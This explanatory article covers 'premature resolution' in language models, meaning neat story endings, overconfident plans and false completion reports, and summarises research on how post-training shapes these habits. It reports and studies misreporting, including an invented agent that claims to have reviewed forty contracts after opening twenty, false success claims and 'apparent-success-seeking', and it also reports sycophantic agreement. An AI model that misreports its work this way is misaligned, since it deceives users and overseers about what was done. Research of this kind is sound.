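# Premature Resolution in Language Models: Tidy Stories, Optimistic Plans and False Reports of Completion

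## What does premature resolution mean, and how are models trained?

Premature resolution means presenting a conflict, a plan or a task as settled earlier, more favourably or more completely than the material justifies. Critics say that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do this in the stories they write, the plans they draw up and the reports they give at the end of a job. Three invented cases illustrate the criticism.

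A user asks a model to write a reunion scene for two sisters who have not spoken since one sold their dead father's house without telling the other. Both sisters are crying by the fourth paragraph and have hugged by the fifth, and nobody mentions the house again.

A small museum asks a model for a plan to move its collection to a new building in ten weeks. The model returns ten weekly steps, each starting when the last one ends, with the reopening party in week ten. No step allows for a late lorry or a cracked display case.

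An agent (a language model that uses tools over many steps to carry out a task) gets forty contracts and has to find which ones lack a particular clause. It opens twenty of them and writes: "All done. I reviewed all forty contracts, and three lack the clause."

### Three properties in one word

The word "resolution" covers three properties that don't always occur together: the outcome is good, it comes early, and it leaves no loose ends. *Hamlet* ties up almost every thread, but the ending comes late and almost everyone dies. A doctor's letter can give good news and still list two more tests to be done.

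The sisters' scene has all three properties. The museum's plan has a good outcome and no loose ends, but "early" doesn't describe it well, since every plan comes before the event. The plan goes wrong by treating open questions, such as whether the lorry will arrive, as answered. The contracts agent stopped early and hid a large loose end, but the news it reported was not especially good. An agent could even stop early with bad news, for example by declaring after one attempt that nobody can fix a bug, which would be premature but hardly optimistic.

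Evidence about one property is therefore not evidence about the others. A count of happy endings does not show whether the quarrels in those stories end too soon. A test of whether agents disclose unread files measures completeness, not cheerfulness. Such results cannot be combined to show a generally rosy outlook, because they measure different things.

### What a story, a plan and a report can be checked against

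A work report is an agent's account to the user of what it did and achieved. It can be checked against the transcript, the full record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to review sets of files, then checks the tool results to see which files' contents reached the model. The rule is lenient, since a whole file counts as read if the tool results include even one line that appears in no other file. An overclaim is a statement that the agent's own transcript contradicts, such as a claim to have reviewed every file when the transcript shows that one was untouched. If the report neither mentions the gap nor explicitly denies it, that is an omission.

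Neither label depends on whether the answer is right. The contracts agent may have gotten the number of missing clauses right by luck, but its claim to have reviewed forty contracts would still be false. An agent can also truthfully list every command it ran and then report success when the database never received the new records. This is a false success, a claim of completion that the state of the environment contradicts. Detecting it requires checking the database as well as the list of commands.

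When someone writes a plan, nobody yet knows whether it will succeed. Even once the result is known, it is weak evidence about whether the prediction was overconfident, because a plan with a 90% chance of success still fails one time in ten. Measuring overconfidence takes many plans. Suppose a model gives each of fifty plans a 90% chance of success and thirty succeed. Its average prediction exceeds the success rate by 30 percentage points, and that difference is its overconfidence. This calculation isn't possible for a plan without a stated probability, like the museum's, but a reader can still point to the missing steps and argue about how likely the trouble was.

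A story has no such fact to contradict, so researchers compare it with other stories, and the result depends largely on which ones they choose. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took human stories from *The New Yorker*, writing workshops and a self-publishing site, cut them off at four points, and compared models' continuations with the original text. They note that the model would look largely faithful if compared only with the self-published stories, while the gaps would look catastrophic if it were compared only with *The New Yorker*. They make no claim about which stories are better.

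A false report is therefore an error, while a tidy story is a matter of taste unless the user's request settles how the story should end. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes a sample request for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home. A story that left the bear friendless and lost at sea would not follow that request. Likewise, if the user with the two sisters had asked for a meeting that fails, the hug would be an error.

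### The stages of training

Developers train a chatbot in stages, and the later stages are most suspected of causing premature resolution. Most companies don't publish the details of their training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a useful exception, a family of open models for which the Allen Institute for AI published the data and the intermediate versions along with the finished models.

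Text prediction is the first stage of training and takes the most computing. The training program feeds the model enormous amounts of text, cut into tokens (chunks of words), and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to whichever token comes next. The model then generates text by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in this stage. Together with two shorter stages of the same kind, it took about 47 of the 56 days spent on the larger reasoning model. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but Ouyang and colleagues point out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions.

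Everything after that is post-training, which usually begins with imitation. The model still learns by predicting tokens, but now from examples of requests with good answers. Ouyang and colleagues, then at OpenAI, hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage, many with answers the contractors wrote. Today other models write many of the examples. Ettinger and colleagues, for instance, replaced answers from older OpenAI models with answers from GPT-4.1. One company's model can therefore pick up habits from another's before any training on preferences.

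Preference training works from comparisons. Someone sees two answers to the same prompt, A and B, and picks one. A second model, the reward model, then learns to give each answer a score r such that the scores predict the picks:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being picked, a one-point lead gives it 73%, and a three-point lead gives it 95%. Adding ten points to both scores changes nothing, because only the difference between them matters. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that an answer is true. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* stresses that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternatives shown. The single score also has to represent many qualities at once, including honesty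 and helpfulness, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* points out.

In the original method the language model next writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process could run off towards odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and training maximises

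average score − β × drift

where drift measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they began. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point, Lambert explains, and a small one leaves it freer to chase the score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and without a restraint the model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers and lose its variety. The second reason bears directly on fiction, where even a slight preference for one sort of ending can grow in training.

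Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not use a separate reward model. DPO uses the pairs to adjust the language model directly, making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the starting model. Pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly get more weight. The ratio between an answer's new probability and its old one serves as the score, and β still limits the drift.

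Preference training can be done without asking people which answers they prefer. For Olmo 3's reasoning models, Ettinger and colleagues had a large model write every preferred answer and a much smaller, weaker one write every rejected answer, and nobody compared the two. For the ordinary chat models, they added pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged. If a model trained in these ways writes tidy endings, human raters' tastes are at most an indirect cause.

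The last stage is reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks that a program can check. The model attempts a problem, and a grader, meaning whatever assigns the reward, scores the attempt. In Olmo 3, the grader for mathematics compares the final answer with a reference and gives 1 or 0. For code it runs tests, and for instructions such as a word limit it checks each constraint. About a fifth of the roughly 105,000 prompts for the reasoning models are general chat, which a program can't check in this way, so another language model reads the response and scores its quality between 0 and 1, sometimes without a reference answer. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the drift penalty at this stage and report that training stayed stable without it.

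Developers keep changing the order of these stages and the weight they give each one. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, describe a shift from a single pipeline in 2022 to large-scale reinforcement learning in 2025, and then to recipes in 2026 that train many specialist models and merge them into one. These changes make it hard to identify what causes premature resolution. Researchers can compare a model before and after each stage only where the developer has released the intermediate versions, and the agents that people most often accuse of false reports are mostly closed commercial products.

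### Overclaims, hallucinations, sycophancy and lies

An overclaim is easy to confuse with three better-known faults. One is hallucination, which is invented content that a reader checks against the world or a source document. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, counted information absent from the input as hallucination in summaries and similar tasks. An overclaim is about the agent's own actions, and the evidence against it is already in the agent's context. The contracts agent's context showed how many files it had opened.

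Sycophancy depends on the user. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, separate sycophantic praise, which is excessive flattery, from sycophantic agreement, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. The contracts agent had no user opinion to echo. If its user had written "you must be nearly through them all by now", sycophancy and premature resolution could have overlapped.

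In the same study, Blank and colleagues used released intermediate versions of the smaller Olmo 3 chat model to measure how sycophancy changed during training. They asked factual questions, pushed back on correct answers, and counted how often the model gave way. The rate was 12% after imitation training and 32% after preference training, and it held steady through the last stage. The preference data contained no explicit example of the behaviour. When they retrained the model on only the pairs from the large and the small model, the rate was 35%; when they swapped the preferred and rejected answers, it fell to 0.6%. So preference training can teach a habit that no single pair shows. This is good evidence about sycophancy, but for tidy stories and false reports it shows only that they could arise the same way.

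To lie, in the usual sense, is to say something you believe is false in order to deceive. Smyth and colleagues deliberately leave intent out of their definition, so an overclaim may or may not be a lie. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar distinction based on his own use of agents. He has often seen extremely misleading output on very hard tasks, and attributes it to what he calls apparent-success-seeking, a general tendency to appear to have done well. But he had not seen the models, at least Anthropic's, lie in a direct, clear and obviously intentional way.

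### One cause or several

It is a hypothesis that the three behaviours share a cause. It connects computational studies of fiction, studies of how well models predict success, and tests of agents, which developed separately. The hypothesis is roughly that graders in post-training favour output that looks settled, and that a model that learns to produce such output in one kind of work then does so in others. Smyth and colleagues offer something like the first half as a possible explanation for overclaims, but say that testing it was beyond the scope of their study. Li and colleagues can trace changes in fiction to particular stages of training, but not to any particular data or reward.

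These problems could also have separate causes. Stories might end neatly because the example stories did. Plans might leave out failure because the plans people write leave it out, in which case text prediction alone would be enough to explain the problem. Agents might claim to have done full reviews because no grader opened the transcript. The strongest support for a shared cause would be an experiment in which rewarding a single model for honest work reports also made its story endings less tidy.

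## Do AI-written stories end too neatly?

AI-written stories do, on average, end more neatly than published fiction. The broadest evidence is that they spell out their themes and have fewer plot threads. Researchers have counted happy endings mainly in stories by older models, and the most striking figures on early endings shrink when the stories compared are of similar length.

### Happy endings

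The fullest count of story outcomes is in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which tested GPT-4, then one of the strongest models available. The researchers collected 819 plot synopses of recent films from Wikipedia, skipping well-known films that GPT-4 might have memorised. They altered the names, gave GPT-4 each film's new title, opening situation and genre, and asked it to write its own synopsis. Annotators with a background in English or story analysis then sorted 440 of the synopses into seven shapes, most of which go back to the novelist Kurt Vonnegut. Each shape describes how the main character's fortunes change. In "Man in a Hole", for example, the character gets into trouble and then gets out of it.

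Gradual falls made up 14.6% of the human synopses and 1.3% of GPT-4's. The "Oedipus" shape, in which a recovery gives way to a final fall, made up 9.3% of the human synopses and 1.7% of GPT-4's. Gradual rises were more common in GPT-4's synopses, at 13.0% compared with 4.4%. More than half of GPT-4's plots were Man in a Hole, which was also the most common human shape, so GPT-4 overused a shape that screenwriters already favor. The annotators agreed fairly well on the shapes (a kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so their disagreements are very unlikely to explain the tenfold gap in gradual falls.

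That count covers only one model writing summaries of about 700 words, and nobody seems to have repeated it on newer models. The evidence on newer models is narrower. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026), a survey, describes a 2026 study of stories about noncitizens. In that study, ChatGPT and Gemini defaulted to a hero's journey towards economic success and good feeling, and gave little room to trauma or irregular immigration status.

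A cheerful ending is also easier to reach if the trouble was small. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) asked gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries, changing only the nationality in the prompt. In the typical American story, a woman comes home from the big city, learns that a developer wants to knock down the old buildings or that people have lost touch with their history, organises a community event, and stays. In the Norwegian version, forest spirits tell her about the problem. In one Ghanaian story, the young people are on their smartphones until a festival with traditional dances wins them over. Some Indian protagonists leave their village to get an education, but many come back.

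Rettberg and Wigers combined word counts over the whole set with close reading of selected countries. They had no matching set of human stories, and they point out that Hallmark films were following a formula long before AI. In *The AI-Fiction Paradox*, the literary scholar Katherine Elkins (2026) criticizes the study for using only one model and one prompt, and argues that claims about what a model cannot do may be claims about how someone prompted it. Her own early experiments, with older models she had further trained on particular authors, produced much stranger writing, including invitations to smoke weed. That is a good argument against reading the festival plot as a limit on ability, but a weaker defense of the default, which is what someone who types a plain request will get.

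### Complete endings

The largest comparison is *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026). It took 10,272 human short stories from Books3, a large collection of copyrighted books, and used a model to write a prompt that could have produced each one. It then gave every prompt to five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. After 24 refusals, there were 61,608 stories, including the human ones, averaging about 4,750 words.

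To find out how the stories differed, Russell and colleagues first had GPT-5.1 turn 600 of them into structured outlines of characters, events, timeline and withheld information, so that prose style would matter less. With authorship hidden, GPT-5.1 then compared the outlines for the same prompt and proposed questions with a fixed set of possible answers, such as whether the protagonist's choices or outside events resolve the plot. Merging duplicates left 304 questions, which Gemini 3 Flash answered for every story. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell human stories from AI ones by these answers. Without the style questions, it scored 93.2% on a measure that gives the human and AI groups equal weight.

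Several of the answers that separated the two groups best bear on how stories resolve:

| Feature | Human stories | AI stories |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator comments openly on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| Protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 46% | 69% |
| Resolution comes through inner understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Protagonist's choices are morally mixed | 59% | 38% |

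Russell and colleagues also write that AI stories have fewer loose ends and that human authors are more comfortable with ambiguous endings, but they give no separate percentage for loose ends. The subplot figure is the nearest substitute, since a story with one plot has less to leave unresolved. The acceptance figure is harder to interpret. If one of the two sisters in the invented reunion scene comes to accept that the house is gone, her feelings are settled, but the quarrel may not be. Many of the human stories are tidy too. More than half have no subplots, and about half have a narrator who comments on the theme. These figures also come from a list of 30 features that Russell and colleagues selected partly for the size of the gap between AI and human stories, so they overstate the difference for a typical feature.

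Tidy endings don't have to come with cheerfulness. Gemini 3 Flash had the tidiest endings of the five models, yet 88% of its stories had bleak and oppressive settings. A story with a bleak setting can still end happily, but a general tendency toward cheerfulness probably doesn't explain the model's tidy endings.

To test Gemini's labels, two people answered 240 of the questions about 12 stories. Their agreement with Gemini averaged a kappa of 0.84, higher than their agreement with each other (0.74). Gemini also gave nearly the same answers over five runs. But 12 stories is a small check on labels for 61,608, and Gemini wrote a fifth of the AI stories it labelled.

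The other controls tested the classifier. It still scored 93.2% on human and AI stories matched for length. Rewriting 278 Gemini stories to remove clichés and purple prose lowered its score only from 95.5% to 93.9%, and dropping the prompts that had led a model to reproduce existing text made almost no difference. So human and AI stories differ in structure as well as wording.

The prompts may account for part of the difference. The model that wrote them was told to convey each original story's essence, theme or style in one paragraph of at most 120 words. One prompt is for a story about a bone specialist who takes on police work, "forever altering her perspective on the living and the dead". A model that follows this prompt will write about an inner change, will probably state that change explicitly, and has only one plot line to work with. The human writers did not work from prompts like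 these. Giving human writers the same prompts would show how much of the tidiness comes from the models.

### Early endings

In the film synopses, the annotators also marked five turning points. The first three, which set up the situation and the goal, came at about the same places in the human and GPT-4 versions. The last two, the major setback and the climax, came earlier in GPT-4's. Tian and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 tended to introduce these two briefly and resolve them quickly, which left the plots flat.

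A newer method measures how soon a story gives its ending away. Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Spoiler Alert*, call it 100-Endings. It starts from the idea of narrative tension, a reader's sustained uncertainty about how a story will turn out, and uses a language model in place of the reader. The method has four steps:

1. Stop after a sentence and give a model, Qwen3-32B, only the text so far.
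2. Have it predict the ending 100 separate times.
3. Have a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, compare each prediction with the real remainder of the story and answer yes or no.
4. Move on to the next sentence, covering the stretch from 10% to 99% of the text and skipping points that follow very short sentences.

The share of failed predictions at point i is the "no-rate":

no-rate(i) = 1 − (number of matching predictions at i) / 100

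The story's score is the average of no-rate(i) over all the points. A score near 1 means the ending stayed unpredictable, and a score near 0 means the model could predict it at almost every point.

Suppose the story of the two sisters is tested at only five points, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 95% of the way through, and that 10, 20, 55, 85 and 95 of the 100 predictions at each point match. The no-rates are then 0.90, 0.80, 0.45, 0.15 and 0.05, and the story's score is their average, 0.47. The late score averages only the points from 80% onwards, so it is 0.10. In a second version, the sisters might still part for good on the last page, and the no-rates are 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. That version scores 0.77 overall and 0.65 late.

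Sui and colleagues also calculate how much tension remains after a peak. For each point where the no-rate is higher than at its neighbours, they find the lowest value over the next ten points. If the no-rate falls from a peak of 0.80 to a low of 0.40, 50% of the tension remains.

They compared 261 *New Yorker* stories with 320 stories by the ten models at the top of EQ-Bench, a public ranking of creative writing. They added 100 amateur stories from Tell Me a Story, a curated collection, and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can post. EQ-Bench has its own scoring system, a rubric of 22 criteria that Claude Sonnet 4 applies, and it produces a very different order:

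| Stories | Average no-rate | Late no-rate | Kept after a peak | EQ-Bench rubric (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New Yorker* | 0.765 | 0.607 | 52% | 78.6 |
| Tell Me a Story | 0.693 | 0.311 | 39% | 60.9 |
| StoryStar | 0.656 | 0.375 | 35% | 45.8 |
| Ten top models | 0.630 | 0.215 | 23% | 81.9 |

In the last fifth of a *New Yorker* story, about 61 of 100 predictions still fail, compared with about 22 for a model's story. But the amateurs' stories score closer to the models' than to the *New Yorker*'s in that last fifth. Much of the gap between the *New Yorker* and the models therefore also separates the *New Yorker* from the amateurs.

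Length also explains some of the gap. The *New Yorker* stories average about 3,400 words and the models' about 1,400, so after the 80% mark the magazine's writers have about 670 words left for something unexpected and the models about 270. Among stories of 1,070 to 1,789 words, the late scores are 0.325 for the *New Yorker* and 0.222 for the models, a gap of 0.10 compared with 0.39 overall. Between 1,789 and 3,125 words, where both groups have a fair number of stories, the scores are 0.551 and 0.295. Sui and colleagues write that the models come last in every length band, but the StoryStar amateurs score lower in the shorter of these two bands, at 0.202. The *New Yorker* has the highest late score in every band, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

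Genre seems to matter less. *New Yorker* love stories had a higher average no-rate than the models' romances, 0.746 to 0.564. The rates for horror stories were nearly the same, though only five of those stories came from the magazine.

### Does a model find other models easy to predict?

Qwen may be better at predicting stories by other models than stories by people. Sui and colleagues used Qwen only to measure the stories, so no model predicted its own writing. But Qwen could still have this advantage if models share storytelling habits, and Russell and colleagues found that they do. Measured by answers to the narrative questions, the human stories were on average 1.6 times as far from each model's stories as the models' stories were from one another. A sixth model, such as Qwen, could well have picked up the same habits.

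When Sui and colleagues repeated the full test four times on the same stories, the average no-rate changed by about 0.001. Two outside models judged Qwen's predictions to be equally varied for *New Yorker* and AI stories, so the difference can't be explained by Qwen making the same guess 100 times for one group. If Qwen had memorised some of the *New Yorker* stories, which go back to 1945, they would have looked more predictable and the gap would have narrowed. Liu, Joshi and Dawson also cite a 2025 study in which human-written endings were rated more surprising, on six criteria, and were better liked. These are reasons to believe there is a difference, but they don't show how much of the measured gap comes from using a model as the reader.

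The direct test would be to ask people to guess the endings of both kinds of story. The human validation in *Spoiler Alert* doesn't do this, because all six of its stories came from models. Five humanities scholars rated how well each story held its tension, from 1 to 5. Their average ratings put 11 of the 15 pairs of stories in the same order as the no-rate. The rank correlation was 0.66, which could easily be luck with only six stories (p = 0.16), and Sui and colleagues don't present it as significant. Unpredictability may be necessary for tension, as the paper argues, but it isn't enough, since the two least predictable stories had almost the same no-rate (0.865 and 0.858) and the scholars gave them 2.6 and 4.8.

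Three of the scholars also checked the smaller Qwen model's yes-or-no verdicts on 600 predicted endings. Any two scholars agreed about 70% of the time, and the model agreed with a single scholar about 63% of the time. The model's agreement with the scholars was weakest in the last third of the stories (a kappa of 0.27), where the scholars agreed with each other most (0.50). The paper's most striking result is the score for that last third. The scholars were also told to accept a prediction only if its specific event took place, while the model could accept one with a matching emotional arc. The model could therefore rate a story as predictable because it follows a familiar emotional course, even if no one could have guessed what happens.

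One of the paper's examples raises a similar doubt. The prompt asks for a story about a film actor who hides from photographers in a Welsh bookshop, with a quiet, ambiguous ending. In Claude Sonnet 4.6's story, the owner offers him tea in the back room about two-thirds of the way through, and the no-rate collapses from then on. Sui and colleagues see a romance that the model has resolved too soon. But the story ends with the two drinking tea and neither suggesting that he leave, which a reader could fairly call ambiguous. Qwen could predict the story's direction, but that doesn't mean the story had resolved.

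### Why does EQ-Bench rank the models higher?

Sui and colleagues find it implausible that models writing in a single pass would outdo professional authors whose stories have gone through months of revision and competitive selection. They conclude that the rubric leaves out tension. The models lead the 53 *New Yorker* stories by only a few points, but the missing criterion can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 still scored 83.9 to the *New Yorker*'s 78.4 on the eight criteria closest to tension, one of which penalises unwarranted positivity in endings.

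Reward models, which score outputs in preference training, may be part of the problem. *StoryAlign* (2026) tested reward models on pairs of stories and found them much less accurate when one story was by a human and the other by a model than when both were by models. The human story was always the right answer in the mixed pairs, so the result shows a bias towards AI fiction. If scores like these guide training, they could reinforce the habits that readers complain about, but testing this requires comparing training stages, as Li and colleagues did.

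The case for 100-Endings is also somewhat circular. Sui and colleagues trust the method partly because it ranks the *New Yorker* first, so that ranking can't also count as an independent finding.

### What a detailed plan changes

The models can do better on this measure with a pipeline built by Sui and colleagues. A model first studies a well-known story and lists seven of its scenes, with the technique used in each. It then adapts the list into a plan for its own story, setting out what each scene reveals, what it holds back and how the stakes rise. Finally, it writes the story, under an instruction to sustain tension.

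On the same 32 prompts, the late no-rate rose from 0.137 to 0.340 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 0.185 to 0.296 for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 0.329 to 0.443 for GPT-5.2. All three gains were statistically significant, while the EQ-Bench scores did not change significantly. The best result was still well below the *New Yorker*'s 0.607. Leaving out the study of a well-known story made no detectable difference for Sonnet, so the gains seem to come from the detailed plan and the writing step that follows it. Tian and colleagues similarly found in 2024 that building turning points into the prompt improved suspense and engagement by about 40% over plain prompting. This supports Elkins's view that the flat plots are partly due to how people prompt the models.

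Human readers might not see the same improvement. Sui and colleagues used the scholars' verdicts on the 600 predictions to estimate the no-rates with human judges. The rate stayed at 0.670 for the stories written without a plan but fell from 0.690 to 0.580 for the pipeline stories, putting them below the unplanned ones. The scholars had often recognised a predicted event in the real ending that the model had labelled as unmatched. Because the estimate is based on only six stories, Sui and colleagues treat it as a caution and draw no conclusion about which stories were harder to predict.

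## Does preference training make stories tidier?

In the most direct test so far, preference training made a model's fiction flatter and more uniform. But most of the conflict had already disappeared during imitation training, and the test did not measure whether the endings were tidier.

### One model at four stages of training

Li and colleagues tested four versions of the larger Olmo 3 chat model, saved after text prediction, imitation training, preference training and the final reinforcement learning. They cut 3,023 *New Yorker* stories, 230 workshop stories and 100 self-published stories after 40, 60, 80 and 90% of the sentences, and had each version write five continuations from every cut. They compared these continuations with the author's own text from the same point on.

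A trained classifier tracks emotion by giving each sentence a single label. Anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust count as conflict, while curiosity, confusion and realisation are grouped with surprise. To track topics, each sentence is converted into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the distance from each sentence to the next is measured. The unevenness score is the standard deviation of those distances divided by their average, so a story that lingers on one subject and then jumps to another scores higher than one that moves in equal steps.

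These are the results for the *New Yorker* stories, with emotions as a share of sentences:

| | Human | Text prediction | Imitation | Preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20.0% | 46.7% | 10.6% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| Surprise | 21.0% | 32.5% | 26.0% | 13.6% | 13.0% |
| Neutral | 28.7% | 13.2% | 35.0% | 43.1% | 45.1% |
| Fear | 8.0% | 2.1% | 8.6% | 10.2% | 10.3% |
| Sadness | 8.6% | 2.0% | 9.0% | 11.0% | 10.9% |
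| Warmth | 6.4% | 1.5% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 5.6% |
| Unevenness of topic shifts | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |

The final model's stories move between topics in slightly longer steps, on average, than the human authors' stories, but the steps vary less in size. In one of the paper's examples, the human author jumps from a night in the pub to election day, while the model keeps the friends in the pub discussing the same plan.

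The final model's stories aren't clearly happier either. They have slightly more sadness and fear than the human ones and slightly less warmth. The figures also don't measure whether anything has been resolved. If the two sisters in the invented reunion scene stopped shouting and talked stiffly about train times, the conflict count would fall, but their quarrel over the house would still be unresolved. A story could also have a high conflict count and end in reconciliation. Li and colleagues did not ask readers whether the continuations felt flat or too neat.

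The classifier also missed nearly half of the test sentences labelled as conflict or surprise. Li and colleagues argue that such errors shrink the measured gap between human and AI stories, because they affect both groups in the same way. That is reasonable if the classifier misclassifies human and AI prose about equally often.

### Which stage removed what?

Conflict fell by 39 percentage points between the first version and the last, and 36 of those points were lost in the step from text prediction to imitation. Preference training removed only about two more. It mainly reduced surprise, which fell by almost half, from above the human level to well below it. The final reinforcement learning changed very little.

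The first version is an odd starting point, though. Its *New Yorker* continuations averaged only 12 sentences, compared with 56 in the human text, and its sentences were extremely long. It was also given only the story so far, while the three later versions received chat-format instructions to continue the story "to its conclusion" in about a given number of words. We therefore can't separate the effect of imitation training on the big drop in conflict from the effect of the prompt.

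To separate the two, Li and colleagues gave the first version the same instructions as plain text. The combined share of conflict and surprise fell from 79.0% to 68.9%, compared with 36.5% after imitation training, so the instructions account for roughly a quarter of the drop seen after imitation training. They account for much more of the loss of variety in style. The variation between *New Yorker* continuations fell from 3.02 times the human level to 0.70 with the instructions alone, and to 0.52 after imitation training.

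This control left out the special markers that a chat format puts around each message. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that these markers make a model's writing considerably less varied in tasks like story completion, even at settings that make its word choices more random. Some of the apparent effect of imitation training may therefore still come from formatting.

Comparing the versions after imitation training and after preference training is cleaner, because both had the same prompt and format and wrote continuations of similar length. Li and colleagues also compared each version's five continuations of the same opening with one another, which avoids comparing one model with hundreds of human authors. The variation in style among the five was 83% of the first version's level after imitation training and 37% after preference training. This is the best evidence in the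 study that preference training makes fiction less varied.

The effect was smaller near the end of a story. When the models took over 40% of the way through, preference training cut the combined share of conflict and surprise by about 20 percentage points, and topic shifts became clearly more even. When they took over at 90%, it cut the share by about 9 points and left the unevenness score at 0.078. The later continuations are almost entirely endings, so they matter most for tidiness.

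Li and colleagues also compared the first and finished versions of three other models, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. The combined share of conflict and surprise fell for every model on every set of stories. In Olmo, post-training took the share from far above the human level to far below it, and Li and colleagues use this to argue that post-training does more than correct an initial excess of conflict and surprise. But this overshoot may be particular to Olmo, since the finished versions of the other three models were within about two points of the human authors on *New Yorker* stories and above them on both sets of amateur stories.

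### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

Preference training can turn a mild taste into something close to a rule. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, give the formula for the best possible result of training with a reward model and a penalty for drift:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Here π_ref(y) is the probability that the starting model writes story y, r(y) is the story's score, β is the strength of the drift penalty, and π(y) is the probability after training. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to rescale the results to sum to 1. DPO, the method used in Olmo's preference stage, is designed to reach the same optimum.

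Suppose a model ends the sisters' story with a hug half the time and with a final parting the other half. The hug scores 1, the parting scores 0, and β is 0.5. The hug's weight is 0.5 × exp(2), or about 3.69, and the parting's weight is 0.5 × exp(0), or 0.5. The hug's share of the endings rises from 50% to 3.69/4.19, or 88%.

A one-point lead means that raters would pick the hug in 73% of comparisons. If β were 1, the trained model would also write it 73% of the time and so would match the raters. Below 1, training exaggerates their preference:

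| Raters who pick the hug | Hugs after training, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 73% | 73% | 88% | over 99.9% |

With a weak enough penalty, a slight preference among raters could produce a model that almost always writes the hug. An ending that starts out rare can also become common. If one story in ten ended with a hug at first, a one-point lead and a β of 0.5 would raise that to 45%.

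Real training only approximates this. In a test with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap between their trained models and the optimum, though longer training largely closed it. They used a β of 0.1 for one set of summaries and 0.03 for another. Because they had rescaled the scores, readers can't look up those values directly in the table above.

Researchers trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to write happier fiction. The model continued short excerpts from books by about a sentence, and labellers chose the most "positive and happy" of four continuations. Training on 5,000 of these choices was enough for labellers to prefer the trained model's text to the original model's in 88% of comparisons. In one excerpt, three characters who want to help some terrified villagers walk up to the counter of a police station. In the original model's continuations,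 they introduce themselves or ask for an officer. In all three printed samples from the trained model, the policeman smiles at them, and in one his eyes twinkle.

Janus (2022) repeats an extreme example from the same period in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, an essay on a trained model's tendency to produce the same few outputs. The anecdote comes from Paul Christiano, one of Ziegler's co-authors. While he was at OpenAI, the team accidentally trained a model too hard against a reward for positive sentiment, and its stories drifted to a wedding party whatever the opening. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model broke off the story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

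The account is second-hand and has no figures, and the openings all came from a fiction dataset. It fits the formula well, since training with a reward model that scores weddings above every other happy event will favour them more and more as the restraint weakens. But both cases began with an explicit reward for happiness, so they show what training can do with a preference, not what people prefer when nobody tells them to reward cheerfulness.

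### What do the preferences favour?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Verbalized Sampling* that people tend to favour familiar text. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. They then measured how probable each answer was under two models trained only to predict text. With both models, the more probable answer tended to have the higher helpfulness rating.

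They describe this bias by splitting the score in two:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α × log π_ref(y)

The first part is the answer's real merit, and the second is a bonus for being typical, with a size set by α. Their estimates of α were 0.57 with one model and 0.65 with the other, both clearly above zero. Putting this score into the formula for the optimum gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

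Any positive α raises the starting model's probabilities to a power greater than 1, which makes common answers more common. For example, suppose the starting model writes two equally good endings 60% and 40% of the time. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the exponent is 3, and the more common ending rises to 77%. The bonus matters most when no answer is clearly better than the others, and Zhang and colleagues give creative writing as a typical case.

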